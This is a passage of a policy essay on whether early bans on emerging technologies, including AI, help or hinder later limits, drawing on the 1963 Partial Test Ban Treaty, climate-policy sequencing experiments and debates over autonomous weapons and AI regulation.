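*Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, lists many technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, including some that contemporaries thought inevitable. Edward Teller, one of the inventors of the hydrogen bomb, planned a weapon about 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, but nobody built it. Governments undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and gave up most of them. The United States released a cloud of copper needles in orbit in 1963 to protect its radio communications, then abandoned the project.

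Maas argues that such lists are too short. People remember the weapons that armies used and the treaties that failed better than the machines that were designed but never built. Some decisions were secret or left no clear records, and some technologies are so absent that nobody thinks to ask why. When historians do know of a decision, they may wrongly assume that the technology could never have worked, and that governments would otherwise have raced to build it. Maas thinks this makes people too pessimistic about restraint.

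That is a fair correction to the view that every useful technology gets built. But it is much weaker support for the opening wedge argument, because few of the cases involve a ban. The Soviet Union cancelled an early computer network after a committee decision. Nuclear-powered aircraft were too dangerous and expensive. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons, which would have spread radioactive dust, although an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. Maas also treats each technology separately and does not ask whether restraint in one case led to restraint in another.

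It is easy to overestimate the effect of Europe's restrictions on crops, because some crops are also not grown where the law allows them. Farmers in Romania, the Czech Republic and Slovakia chose to stop growing GM maize at a time when crop prices and pest numbers could make it unprofitable. Spain permits field trials of gene-edited crops but had none under way in 2022 and 2023, which the *Worldwide study* attributes to a lack of interest.

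Suppose governments ban 20 technologies early and none of them appears. If 70% of early technologies fail anyway, about 14 would have failed without a ban, so the bans stopped only about six, though campaigners could point to all 20 as successes. The bans may have stopped even fewer, because governments find it easiest to ban technologies that look unpromising.

A rule may also discourage work that it doesn't forbid. Maas gives the example of the mechanised sawmill, which people in England neglected for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed it. Something similar may have happened with gene editing. In the Euroseeds survey, companies named uncertainty about future EU policy as one reason for not investing, alongside the cost and length of the approval process. A limit on one technology can therefore slow a related one if investors suspect that the limit will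 be extended.

Maas wrote the essay with advanced AI in mind and does not expect restraining it to be easy. In past cases, restraint was easier when a technology took many steps to build, had an uncertain payoff and earned nothing along the way, or when a single institution controlled it. Mirror life partly fits that description, but AI fits it poorly because companies can sell each version while they work on the next.

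## Does it help to act before a technology is in wide use?

Campaigners for an early ban want to act while a technology still has few owners and few defenders, but nobody yet knows much about what it will do. David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described this problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma, in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. He argued that in a technology's early years, people could control it but know too little about its harms to justify doing so, and that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

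*Social Control of Technological Risks* (Parson, 2016) dates the discovery that car exhaust caused Los Angeles's smog to the 1950s, when Americans already owned tens of millions of cars. Parson, an environmental law professor, thinks regulators usually catch up with this kind of pollution, but he counts that as a success only if the pollution does no sudden or irreversible damage in the meantime.

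Parson considers the dilemma real but milder than Collingridge made it sound, because a new technology often has familiar dangers. A new kind of engine, for example, still burns fuel and gives off gases that chemists understand. Regulators have more trouble when the harm works in an unfamiliar way, depends on how people react, or comes from something hard to define. Parson puts AI in the last group. Some current proposals, for example, would pause recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) asks whether that would cover a coding agent that improves a training pipeline, or one that runs experiments and selects the best results.

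### Why early treaties tend to be shallow

A treaty is also difficult to reach because many governments have to agree on it. *A theory of international technology regulation* (Rabitz, 2025) attributes this difficulty to uncertainty and unequal capacities.

When a technology is new, governments are unsure what harm it could do, whether it will work and whether it will be profitable. They have different information, so they disagree about how much they would lose under a treaty. Only a few countries have the necessary laboratories, patents and experts. Those countries expect most of the benefits and resist strict rules, while the rest worry more about the risks. For example, countries with strong agricultural biotechnology industries have wanted rules that ease exports of genetically modified food, while countries with weak ones have wanted precautionary rules. Governments that disagree this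 much can usually agree only on shallow measures, such as a declaration or voluntary guidelines.

Both obstacles shrink as research answers some of the questions and the technology spreads to more countries, which makes a stronger treaty possible. By then, however, lock-in has made change difficult, because industries, laws and habits depend on the technology and the existing rules. Rabitz writes in a summary of the theory that it will quite often be "too early or too late" for a good solution. Because negotiators build on the early guidelines instead of starting afresh, Rabitz expects rules to go from voluntary to binding while their substance stays much the same.

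Rabitz uses synthetic biology, the design or redesign of living things, as an example of the early stage. The World Health Organization's guidelines on genetically modified mosquitoes are not binding. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have discussed the field without agreeing on specific rules, and decisions under the Convention on Biological Diversity mostly repeat existing commitments. Countries with little synthetic biology of their own ask for a share of the technology or protection from its risks. The United States has opposed international rules that would weaken its companies' intellectual property or require burdensome risk assessments.

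Nuclear power is an example of acting late, when a technology is already in wide use. In 1978 the International Atomic Energy Agency issued non-binding safety standards. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, governments adopted a series of binding agreements. By Rabitz's account, the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety mostly turned existing technical guidance into law rather than taking a new approach. Its provisions on closing unsafe reactors are vague, and its rules on reporting and compliance are weak. Governments had still not settled how much countries must disclose about accidents when the Fukushima reactors failed in 2011.

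Rabitz offers the two cases as illustrations, and only nuclear power bears on the claim that early rules limit later ones. Even there, the early guidelines may not have caused the weaknesses of the 1994 treaty. Rabitz cites the legal scholar Kamminga, who attributes them to rules modelled on the nuclear industry's preferences. An industry that influential might have blocked a stronger treaty even without the guidelines of the 1970s.

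A technology can also be safe even when the treaties governing it are weak. Parson counts nuclear power as a success because engineers and operators built precautions into the plants. The Chernobyl accident killed about 35 people in the short term, and Parson uses an estimate of about 4,000 later deaths from cancer. By comparison, pollution from American coal power stations killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010 alone. Parson acknowledges that a few decades may be too short to judge the risk of rare disasters, and that nuclear waste and the diversion of nuclear material to weapons remain serious problems.

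### When a weak rule becomes the template

Rabitz agrees with campaigners that early rules influence later ones, which is why a weak first rule worries him. The *International Affairs* researchers who wrote of a "gravitational pull" welcomed this influence. But if campaigners accept a weak ban to set a precedent, later negotiators may copy its weaknesses too.

Poor technical standards can last in the same way. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) recounts that in the 1930s one scientist, Kehoe, dominated research on lead in the environment. Kehoe's findings came to set a limit for safe exposure that turned out to be wrong.

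In weapons law, much stronger rules have sometimes followed weak ones, as with the Biological Weapons Convention and the landmine treaty. This may be because no civilian industry depended on these weapons, whereas whole electricity systems depended on nuclear power. If so, a weak first rule is a bigger risk for a technology that companies will sell widely.

American states may be settling on SB 53, California's 2025 reporting law for the most powerful AI models, as a template for regulating AI. The Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* (2026) describes New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as converging with it on transparency. This will please people who think reporting is about the right level of regulation, but those who want a ban have reason to worry that legislators will keep refining the reporting rules instead of considering a ban.

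### Dean Ball's case for waiting

Dean Ball, the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, supports SB 53 but thinks more ambitious rules would be premature. He explained why in a September 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, when he was at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. In June 2026 he announced that he was joining OpenAI, so he now works for a company that such rules would restrict.

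Ball's main argument is that "regulation invites path dependency", so a mistaken early rule may be hard to reverse. His example is open source AI, which anyone can download and modify. It might stop a few companies from becoming too powerful, and if so, an early rule that hindered it would make that danger worse. Ball admits that open source might instead turn out to be terrible, but he argues that nobody knows yet.

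Ball also expects the right rules to depend on unsettled technical questions. An AI system might learn new skills on the job by keeping a very long record of what it has seen, or by changing its own internal settings as it works. He thinks the first would need little change in regulation, while the second would pose a different set of risks. He says 60% or 70% confidence in a forecast might justify a personal investment, but not a law that binds everyone.

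Ball has acted on this view. In 2024 he opposed SB 1047, an earlier California bill on catastrophic risks from AI. About a month after the bill's final amendments, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason through problems, and Ball concluded that serious risks might be closer than he had thought. The next year he backed SB 53, which was much less controversial. He argues that little was lost in the meantime, because no catastrophe occurred that SB 1047 would have prevented. But a year without a catastrophe is weak evidence about a law aimed at rare disasters. The episode also shows that a government might get little warning, since a single release changed a well-informed sceptic's mind.

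Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Ball, made the case for moving sooner. A government that waits until a danger is clear may not have time to build the institutions to deal with it. If it starts early, it can see how a rule works and improve it each year. Wiblin doubted that a moment of clarity would ever come, because AI keeps changing. But he conceded that governments tend to pass rules and then leave them alone, which is a strong reason to avoid passing bad ones.

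Waiting does not guarantee a well-considered rule, either. In the 2026 podcast, Ball complained that the US government had imposed export controls on the most advanced models "with about 90 minutes' notice". In his essay for the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he argues that a supposedly voluntary testing programme had become a licensing system in practice. A government that becomes alarmed when it has no suitable rule ready may improvise one, and that rule can also set a precedent.

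### What campaigners gain by starting early

The best argument for acting early is that fewer people have a reason to object. Parson observes that the benefits of an innovation tend to be immediate and go to particular people, while its harms are delayed and spread widely. Once a product is on sale, its makers and users will defend it, and the people it may harm later are much harder to organise. Weapons follow a similar pattern, as the different outcomes for blinding lasers and landmines in 1995 showed.

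Some technologies also become almost impossible to recall. When Parson was writing, hobbyists could buy a basic gene-editing kit for about $200. Once such tools were widespread, he thought the options were to control research and distribution at an earlier stage or to "give up" and hope for the best.

Even an early ban can meet opposition, because a country that leads in a new technology may defend profits it has not yet made, as the United States has done in synthetic biology. AI as a whole is also no longer at an early stage. Ball himself describes the leading laboratories as a new centre of political and economic power, which by Collingridge's reasoning will make them hard to control. But an early ban is still possible for particular AI abilities or uses that companies have not yet built into their business.

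Whether to wait depends on which mistake is easier to correct. Suppose a technology has a 30% chance of doing 100 units of harm and a 70% chance of providing 40 units of benefit. A government that waits will learn which it is, but if the technology is harmful, the government has only a 20% chance of passing a ban over the new industry's opposition. The expected harm from waiting is therefore 24 units (30% × 80% × 100).

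A government that bans the technology at once avoids the harm, but loses the benefit if the technology is useful and nobody lifts the ban. If the government has a 50% chance of lifting a mistaken ban, its expected loss is 14, so acting early is better. If that chance is only 10%, the loss is about 25, and waiting is slightly better. Ball's worry about path dependence is, in effect, that this chance is low, and campaigners who want their ban to last and spread are trying to lower it.

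### Campaigning without victims

Campaigners for an early ban have no victims to introduce to diplomats, whereas landmine campaigners could introduce people who had lost their legs. The World Economic Forum's *Should we ban weapons that don't even exist yet?* (2016) notes that most progress on arms control in the late twentieth century concerned weapons that armies had already used "with shattering results", though blinding lasers were an exception. The first victims usually appear when a technology enters use, which is also when its makers and users start to defend it.

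A well-understood danger can partly make up for the lack of victims. In the 1970s the chemists Molina and Rowland worked out how chlorofluorocarbons, gases then in wide use, could destroy the ozone layer. Parson reports that the issue quickly became prominent, although controlling the gases took longer. Ball generally advises waiting, but he supports early work on encryption that can withstand quantum computers, because experts have something close to "mathematical certainty" that such machines could break existing codes. However, replacing a code is much easier to accept than giving up a product. Wiblin lists biosecurity, cybersecurity, transparency requirements and protection for whistleblowers among Ball's other exceptions, and none requires a ban on AI.

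When a technology has no victims yet and there is no agreement on how it would cause harm, campaigners against it must rely on forecasts or comparisons with older technologies. If they win a ban and it works, there will still be no victims, so the ban's opponents can say that the danger was imaginary.

### End dates and reviews

Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions they can correct quickly and cheaply. Genus and Stirling explain that he called the cost of correcting a mistaken decision its "control cost". He preferred many small power stations to a few huge ones, for example, because a country can change its plans more easily if it has not committed to a single design. Genus and Stirling complain that writers cite his dilemma far more often than they engage with this advice. LawAI, a research institute, now argues for "radical efforts to preserve optionality" in case AI transforms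 society.

Parson argues that if governments act before they know much, they must be able to tighten, loosen or redirect their rules as they learn. This applies to bans too, since a ban can also be a mistake. The simplest way to make a ban adjustable is to give it an end date, which turns it into a moratorium.

In the example above, suppose an end date raises the chance that a mistaken ban ends from 10% to 90%, but supporters of a justified ban have only a 40% chance of renewing it. The expected loss falls to about 21, which is lower than the loss from either waiting or passing a ban that is hard to lift. But if renewing the ban is no easier than passing one late, the loss rises to about 27, and waiting would have been better, leaving aside any harm the ban prevented while it lasted.

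A moratorium should be easier to renew if it has kept an industry from forming. The 1899 moratorium on bombing from balloons had no such effect, because it left governments free to develop aircraft. An end date is therefore riskier for a ban on use than for a ban on development.

A review clause requires lawmakers to reconsider a ban but keeps it in force meanwhile. This protects a good ban better than automatic expiry would, though it is also less likely to remove a bad one quickly, as the EU's slow reform of its rules on gene-edited crops suggests.

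Reviewers also need new evidence. If a ban stops all work on a technology, they may know little more after five years than lawmakers did at the start. In the 1970s, scientists feared that moving genes between organisms might create something dangerous, so they paused some of the research while experts assessed the risk. The research then resumed under stricter laboratory safety rules, and the feared catastrophe did not happen. Parson admits that this may have been luck, because the experts had so little evidence. But the pause had a clear purpose, and the scientists who wanted to resume their work had a strong reason to make sure the review took place.

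## Can a first ban make later limits harder to win?

Campaigning for an early ban can also make it harder to win the limits people want most. A partial ban may satisfy people who would otherwise have kept pressing for a full one. If a campaign fails, governments and donors may conclude that a ban is hopeless. And a mild measure may replace a strong one in people's minds even before anyone has adopted either. Most of the evidence on these risks comes from nuclear testing and climate policy.

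### The partial test ban of 1963

The obvious next step after the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, often called the Partial Test Ban Treaty, was a ban on all nuclear tests. In April 1959, the United States and Britain had proposed a ban on atmospheric and underwater tests as a first step towards a complete ban, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that the parties to the 1963 treaty pledged to keep working towards one. The American public was delighted with the treaty. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) quotes the usually skeptical journalist I. F. Stone, who wrote that "peace has broken out".

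The negotiators had spent years trying to ban every test. They failed mainly because an underground explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismograph, and the two sides could not agree on how to check. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes the bargaining. The United States thought eight to ten inspections a year were enough to deter cheating, and Kennedy was willing to accept six or even five. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three, and later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". The negotiators avoided the problem by leaving underground tests out of the treaty.

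Kennedy also had to win over the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, whose opposition would have defeated the treaty in the Senate. In April 1963 they had argued that the country needed "an energetic test program in all environments". They accepted the treaty once the White House met their conditions on testing and on monitoring other countries. Kennedy therefore won the partial ban in part by assuring the strongest opponents of a full ban that testing would continue.

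Nuclear testing continued after the 1963 treaty. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* lists 347 US tests through the end of 1963 and 683 afterwards, and 221 and 494 Soviet tests for the same periods. Together the two countries averaged about 30 tests a year from 1945 to 1963 and about 41 a year from 1964 to 1992, when the United States stopped. After 1963 both tested underground, and Burr and Montford say the treaty turned underground testing into "a routine event". These tests helped weapons designers develop, among other things, warheads small and light enough for one missile to carry several.

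These averages make the treaty look worse than it was. The world's nuclear powers carried out 178 tests in 1962, and the highest total in any year after the treaty was 79, in 1968. The treaty also did a great deal of good, because tests in the atmosphere had spread radioactive fallout and the three governments that signed stopped carrying them out. Burr and Montford cite a tentative American government estimate that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States. France and China did not sign and went on testing in the atmosphere.

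### What happened to the campaign against testing

Before the treaty, stopping nuclear tests had been a popular cause. In late 1959, 77% of Americans wanted to continue the moratorium on testing. That year 64% named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem. By 1965 the figure was 16%, and the issue soon dropped off the list of urgent problems. The Student Peace Union had attracted hundreds of delegates to its conventions, but only 25 came in the spring of 1964, and it disbanded. Boyer also reports that the number of magazine articles about nuclear weapons fell steeply.

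The treaty was only one possible cause. As early as January 1964, Eugene Rabinowitch, who edited the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, attributed the change of mood to the treaty, the end of the Cuban missile crisis and signs of better relations with the Soviet Union. Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* adds that some activists were exhausted after a decade of campaigning. The missile crisis had made 1962 an unusually frightening year, so public concern would probably have fallen somewhat even without a treaty.

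Even so, the treaty removed the part of the problem that had drawn many supporters to the campaign. In 1955 radioactive rain fell on Chicago, and in 1959 strontium-90, a radioactive product of nuclear explosions, began to turn up in wheat and milk. Parents who worried about milk had a personal reason to oppose tests in the atmosphere, but much less reason to oppose underground tests in Nevada, even though these helped to build the same weapons. A partial ban is most likely to weaken a campaign when it ends the harm people notice without ending the harm that worries experts.

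Governments took 33 years to agree on a complete ban. In 1988 some states proposed extending the 1963 treaty to underground tests, but the United States strongly opposed this, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (LTBT)*. Formal talks on a new treaty began in 1994, after Russia and the United States had each stopped testing. *30 years later* (2026), by the international doctors' movement against nuclear weapons IPPNW, describes how the negotiators failed to reach the required consensus. Supporters instead took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996.

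That treaty has never entered into force, because all 44 states listed in an annex must ratify it first. Nine of them, including the United States, China and Russia, are holding it up. Most of the world has nevertheless stopped testing, and only North Korea has exploded a nuclear device this century. In late 2025 the United States and Russia threatened to resume testing (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*), but by September 2026 the United States had not done so.

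The partial treaty probably did not prevent a full ban in 1963. Five years of talks had not produced one, even with strong public support, and the dispute over inspections was still unresolved. The treaty may have done more harm over the next ten or fifteen years, when relations between the superpowers improved but few people were demanding an end to underground tests.

### The case that the treaty helped

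Some historians think the treaty led to further limits. *Test Ban Treaty*, a book excerpt on Perlego, credits it with starting the negotiations that produced the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty and later agreements to reduce nuclear arsenals.

The link to non-proliferation is plausible because Kennedy had wanted a test ban partly to keep other countries from getting the bomb. In March 1963 he warned that 15, 20 or 25 nations might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. During the talks, American and Soviet officials discussed their fears about China and West Germany. Secretary of State Dean Rusk told the Soviet ambassador that both superpowers would be better off if neither country developed nuclear weapons. Negotiators of the later non-proliferation treaty could therefore start from an interest both governments had already acknowledged.

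But if the superpowers shared that interest, they might have agreed on non-proliferation without a test ban. They also first had to settle a dispute over American plans to share control of nuclear weapons with European allies. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study of cooperation between rivals, treats the agreement on nuclear sharing and non-proliferation, reached between 1964 and 1966, as a separate case.

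Both readings of the treaty may be right, because the later limits were of different kinds. The Non-Proliferation Treaty mostly restricted countries that had no nuclear weapons, so the superpowers had their own reasons to want it. A complete test ban would have restricted the superpowers themselves, and their generals opposed it. Boyer lists agreements on space, the ocean floor and anti-missile systems that governments reached after 1963 while the public paid little attention. A first ban may help with later limits that powerful governments already want, but make it harder to win limits that they will accept only under pressure.

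### What a defeat tells the next campaign

In 1999 the US Senate rejected the comprehensive treaty, which fell well short of the two-thirds majority it needed. The Senate has not voted on it since. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* reports that President Obama promised in 2009 to pursue ratification "immediately and aggressively". After his party lost six Senate seats in 2010, he turned instead to a treaty with Russia on nuclear arsenals. That effort succeeded but was "politically draining". President Biden also supported the test ban but never pushed for another vote.

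The defeat may have discouraged these presidents, but Republican senators opposed the treaty both before and after the vote. A president counting likely votes in 2010 would have had good reason to hold back even without the 1999 vote. To some extent, the defeat only revealed how much opposition there was. Revealing it can still damage a campaign, because supporters can no longer hope that the treaty is close to passing.

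An earlier failure had no such lasting effect. The moratorium that Americans supported in 1959 collapsed in September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing. Less than two years later, the governments that had abandoned it signed the 1963 treaty. The missile crisis in between had made both sides keener to agree. A failed first attempt matters less if an event of that size changes what governments want, but campaigners can hardly plan for one.

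In June 2021, 51.6% of Swiss voters rejected a law that would have raised the price of carbon emissions. The government then proposed a milder law based on subsidies, which 59.1% of voters approved in June 2023. *Policy sequencing can increase public support for ambitious climate policy* (Montfort, Fesenfeld and colleagues, 2023) reports both results, along with a survey of voters conducted at the time of the first vote. The government could still pass a climate law after the defeat, but the defeat led it to ask for less, which is a poor result for anyone who wanted higher carbon prices.

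The margin of defeat probably matters too. Supporters can change a few terms and try again after a narrow defeat, but a heavy one suggests that they need different voters. Campaigning for a ban that nobody has tried before is riskier because nobody knows whether the result will be close.

### When a mild measure replaces a strong one

Three behavioural researchers studied the third risk in six experiments on climate policy and pensions, published in *Nature Climate Change* in 2019. The strong climate measure was a carbon tax of $40 a ton. The mild one was a "nudge", a measure that steers people without forbidding or taxing anything. Electricity companies would put households on a renewable energy plan unless they opted out.

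The researchers asked participants to imagine they were policymakers. Some could only accept or reject the tax. Others could choose the tax, the nudge, both or neither, so they did not have to give up the tax to get the nudge. In the first experiment, with 201 people recruited online, 70% supported the tax when it was the only option and 55% when the nudge was also available.

A second experiment, with 800 people, found smaller drops. Support fell from 72% to 63% with the original description of the tax, and from 46% to 38% when the description stressed the costs to consumers. Neither drop was statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

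In the third experiment, 802 people read the costlier description, and the energy nudge cut support for the tax from 45% to 26%. A nudge to save for retirement had no effect, leaving support at 44%. The mild measure reduced support for the strong one only when both dealt with the same problem, which suggests that people were not simply reluctant to adopt two policies at once.

The order of the questions also mattered. In the fourth experiment, with 1,208 people, support for the carbon tax was 61% when people decided on it first and 43% when they decided on the nudge first. In the pension version, support for a higher social security tax fell from 59% to 41% when the nudge came first. Order did not affect support for the energy nudge, which was about 85% either way.

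The researchers found a similar effect among experts when they repeated the test with 641 graduates of a public policy school, more than half of whom had worked on policy. Deciding on the nudge first lowered their support for the carbon tax from 76% to 59%. Support for the pension tax fell from 64% to 54%, though this result is less certain. Across all the environmental experiments, the average effect was 0.30 standard deviations, which is fairly small by the usual standards but could easily decide a close vote.

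The researchers think nudges give people false hope of solving a problem cheaply. Their last experiment tested two ways of correcting that impression. With no extra information, 70% of people who saw the tax first supported it, compared with 60% of those who saw the nudge first. Support for the tax in the nudge-first group rose to 72% when the researchers explained that the nudge would do little to reduce emissions, and to 73% when they pointed out that the carbon tax could pay for cuts in other taxes. Support for the nudge itself barely changed when people were told how little it would achieve (79% instead of 82%).

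These were hypothetical choices, made minutes apart, and a nudge is much milder than most bans. But a ban on something that hardly anyone wants also requires little sacrifice, and could give the same false hope. The experiments also suggest that campaigners can counter this by being frank about how little the first measure will do. They can do that without announcing further bans, which would risk losing the supporters who want only the first.

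The result for the retirement nudge complicates the opening wedge argument, which holds that a first ban helps later ones because the technologies are related. If people see the technologies as parts of one problem, they may also feel that the first ban has dealt with it. If they see two separate problems, the first ban is less likely to displace a second ban but also less likely to help it.

### Climate measures that came before a carbon price

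A mild measure can also raise support for a more demanding one. French researchers asked more than 2,600 people about lowering the motorway speed limit to 110 km/h. Hertie School's *Symbolic measures boost support for ambitious climate action* (2026) reports that support rose from 49% to 75% when people heard that ministers would restrict their own travel, and to 74% when they heard of a ban on private jets. These symbolic measures would hardly reduce emissions, but they made the sacrifice seem fairer. Unlike the American participants, these participants judged the two measures as a package, so they could not choose the symbolic one as a substitute.

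Policy sequencing researchers study whether governments can build support for strict climate measures by starting with popular ones. Legal Planet's *Step-by-Step* describes a "green spiral", a term from the political scientist Nina Kelsey. Subsidies help clean energy companies grow, the companies then lobby for stricter climate policy, and that policy helps them grow further.

Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff (2022), in *Policy Sequencing Towards Carbon Pricing*, looked for such sequences among large economies that had introduced a national carbon price by the end of 2020. Before pricing carbon, these countries had adopted all or almost all of the other kinds of climate measure, such as subsidies, standards and research funding. The carbon price followed the other measures by between 5 and 18 years on average. Countries with more measures already in place tended to set a higher price.

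This pattern fits the hope that early measures make stricter ones easier to adopt, but it does not show that they do. Linsenmeier and colleagues acknowledge that a government already planning a carbon price might adopt other measures first to soften its effects. The sequences also leave out countries that adopted mild measures and then stopped. About 150 countries, with roughly 85% of the world's emissions, had no national carbon price at the end of 2020. A gap of 5 to 18 years is also what we would expect if the mild measures had delayed the carbon price.

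In the Swiss survey, Montfort and colleagues asked 1,511 voters to rate packages of climate policies on a five-point scale. Among voters who said earlier rewards for climate-friendly behaviour had not influenced them, average support fell from 3.04 to 2.66 as the tax on petrol rose from nothing to 0.56 francs a litre. Among those who said the rewards had influenced them, it fell only slightly, from 3.16 to 3.09.

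The researchers call their evidence correlational, and people who already like climate policy may be more inclined to say that it has influenced them. The researchers argue against this explanation by noting that the link was strongest among right-leaning voters. The survey also found that people living near more electric car charging stations were more accepting of a petrol tax, but not of carbon prices in general. Here too, an early measure seems to affect support mainly for later measures on the same subject.

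Sequencing is a doubtful model for early bans because it relies on first steps that give people a benefit. A solar subsidy creates companies that profit from stricter climate laws, and a charging station gives drivers an alternative to petrol. A ban usually doesn't create an industry that would gain from the next ban, unless somebody sells a substitute. Campaigners who want the benefits of sequencing would do better to start with funding for safer alternatives.

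### How likely must the first ban be?

Whether a first campaign is worth the risk to later limits depends partly on its chance of success. Suppose a later ban has a 10% chance if there is no first campaign, a 20% chance if a first campaign wins and a 6% chance if it loses. Because a win adds ten percentage points and a loss takes away four, the campaign helps the later ban only if its own chance of winning exceeds 4/14, or about 29%. A campaign with an even chance of winning raises the later ban's chance to 13%, while one with a 20% chance of winning lowers it to 8.8%.

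If *b* is the later ban's chance without a first campaign, *s* its chance after a success and *f* its chance after a failure, the break-even point is (*b* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*). Changing one number at a time moves it a long way:

| Case | No first campaign | After a win | After a loss | Break-even chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10% | 20% | 6% | 29% |
| A win helps less | 10% | 15% | 6% | 44% |
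| A win helps more | 10% | 30% | 6% | 17% |
| A loss hurts less | 10% | 20% | 9% | 9% |
| A loss hurts more | 10% | 20% | 2% | 44% |
| Later ban less likely anyway | 8% | 20% | 6% | 14% |
| Later ban more likely anyway | 15% | 20% | 6% | 64% |

If a loss did no harm, any chance of winning would justify a first campaign. A first campaign also makes more sense when the later ban looks unlikely, since there is less to lose. But the comparison should include what else campaigners could do with their time and money. If they could raise the later ban's chance from 10% to 13% by working on it directly, the break-even point would rise from 29% to 50%. If goodwill is finite, as Ben worries in the exchange with Aguirre, the later ban's chance after a win would be lower, which would also raise the break-even point.

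The starting case assumes that every win helps, but the history of the test ban gives some reason to doubt this. Suppose half of all wins are partial bans that relieve public pressure and leave the later ban with only an 8% chance. The average chance after a win then falls from 20% to 14%, and the break-even point rises to 50%. If every win were of this kind, even a campaign that was certain to win would make the later ban less likely.

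Once a campaign has begun, though, campaigners who can get nothing stronger should accept a partial ban, because it leaves an 8% chance while a defeat leaves 6%. They might still have been wiser not to start. These figures leave out the direct benefits of the first ban, which for the 1963 treaty included keeping a great deal of strontium-90 out of children's milk.

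## Why do critics say broad bans suit mixed-use technologies badly?

Even if a first ban makes others more likely, that helps only if the later bans are worth having. Critics think broad bans on mixed-use technologies rarely are. They object that nobody can define what to ban, that people can do the same harm by other means, that the public loses the benefits, and that rivals who ignore the ban get ahead.

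### Defining what to ban

The ethicist Wendell Wallach has long supported a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, but in *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* he explains why one is so hard to write. Landmines and blinding lasers were fairly easy to define, and outsiders could prove afterwards that an army had used them. But lethal autonomy is a feature of many different weapons, and armies are likely to hide its use.

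Wallach imagines an army loading Big Dog, a walking robot, with explosives and programming it to go to an enemy outpost and blow up. While it is on its way, the outpost becomes a makeshift hospital. A strict rule on human control would require somebody to check the site again before the explosion. But that rule would also cover weapons that armies have owned for decades, such as cruise missiles, which commanders can do little to redirect after launch. Wallach expects states to insist on a definition that excludes those weapons.

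Both sides in the talks preferred definitions that suited them. The British delegation reserved the word "autonomy" for machines with nearly human abilities, so a ban based on its definition would have covered no weapon that existed at the time. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots called any machine autonomous if it could perform a task without immediate human intervention. Inspectors would struggle with either definition, because the difference between a lethal robot and a harmless one may be a few lines of code, which an army could delete before an inspection and restore afterwards.

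Wallach would start with the moral principle that machines should not make life-and-death decisions about people, and settle the marginal cases later. Campaigners would argue for a broad ban by first citing weapons that no government should want, such as autonomous systems that can launch nuclear warheads. The ban would allow exceptions, for example for defences against incoming missiles, and include a procedure for adding more. Anyone who wanted an exception would have to ensure that people could control the weapon. The two-tier proposal now under discussion would instead ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest.

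Wallach's plan sensibly puts the burden of proof on the army that wants the weapon, but the dispute over definitions would become a dispute over exceptions, and the most powerful armies would probably ask for the most exceptions.

### Doing the same harm by other means

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *AI/ML Is Not Uniquely Powerful Enough To Need Controlling*, points out that people reached the Moon and built precise cruise missiles without anything engineers would now call AI. He thinks they could build slaughterbots without it too, so banning AI in weapons would change nothing. He argues that people who dislike what these weapons do should "work to ban the things they do" rather than the technology.

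This objection is strongest against rules that restrict a specific technique. The EU's rules on gene editing, for example, restricted plants that breeders could legally have produced with radiation. The objection is weaker when the technique makes the harm much cheaper. Suppose an attacker has $1 million, and a drone that hunts people costs $1,000 with AI and $50,000 without it. A ban that kept the AI version off the market would cut the number of drones the attacker could buy from 1,000 to 20.

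Banning the act may also add little, because the laws of war already forbid attacks on civilians. Campaigners try to ban the tool partly because people who intend to commit the act will often ignore the law against it.

Brooks usefully asks anyone who wants to control AI research to say who would have to do what differently, and how that would make the world safer. He had not seen any explicit rules when he wrote the post, but campaigners have since proposed some, including a US bill on superintelligence. He also described AI as "not particularly powerful", which is no longer true.

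### Losing the benefits

Bans can also stop people from using something that would help them. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, mention bans on AI legal advice and resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers. The people who lose out may never know it, because a tenant who cannot afford a lawyer, for example, does not see the advice a chatbot would have given.

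Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing a technology down can give people valuable time to shape its effects. They object to treating existing professions and institutions as fixed and making the technology fit around them. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but patient trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues want to know whether testing could be made faster, while defenders of the present system might simply note the delay.

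The critics' examples are products that people can already try. When a ban comes early, nobody yet knows what the benefits would be, so lawmakers are likely to give them too little weight. On the other hand, promoters of a new technology can promise any benefit, since nobody can check.

Autonomous weapons have a benefit that most banned weapons lacked. Wallach notes that they can replace soldiers and so save their lives, which some people consider a moral duty. He adds that the same benefit may tempt governments to start wars they would otherwise avoid.

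### The UN talks on human cloning

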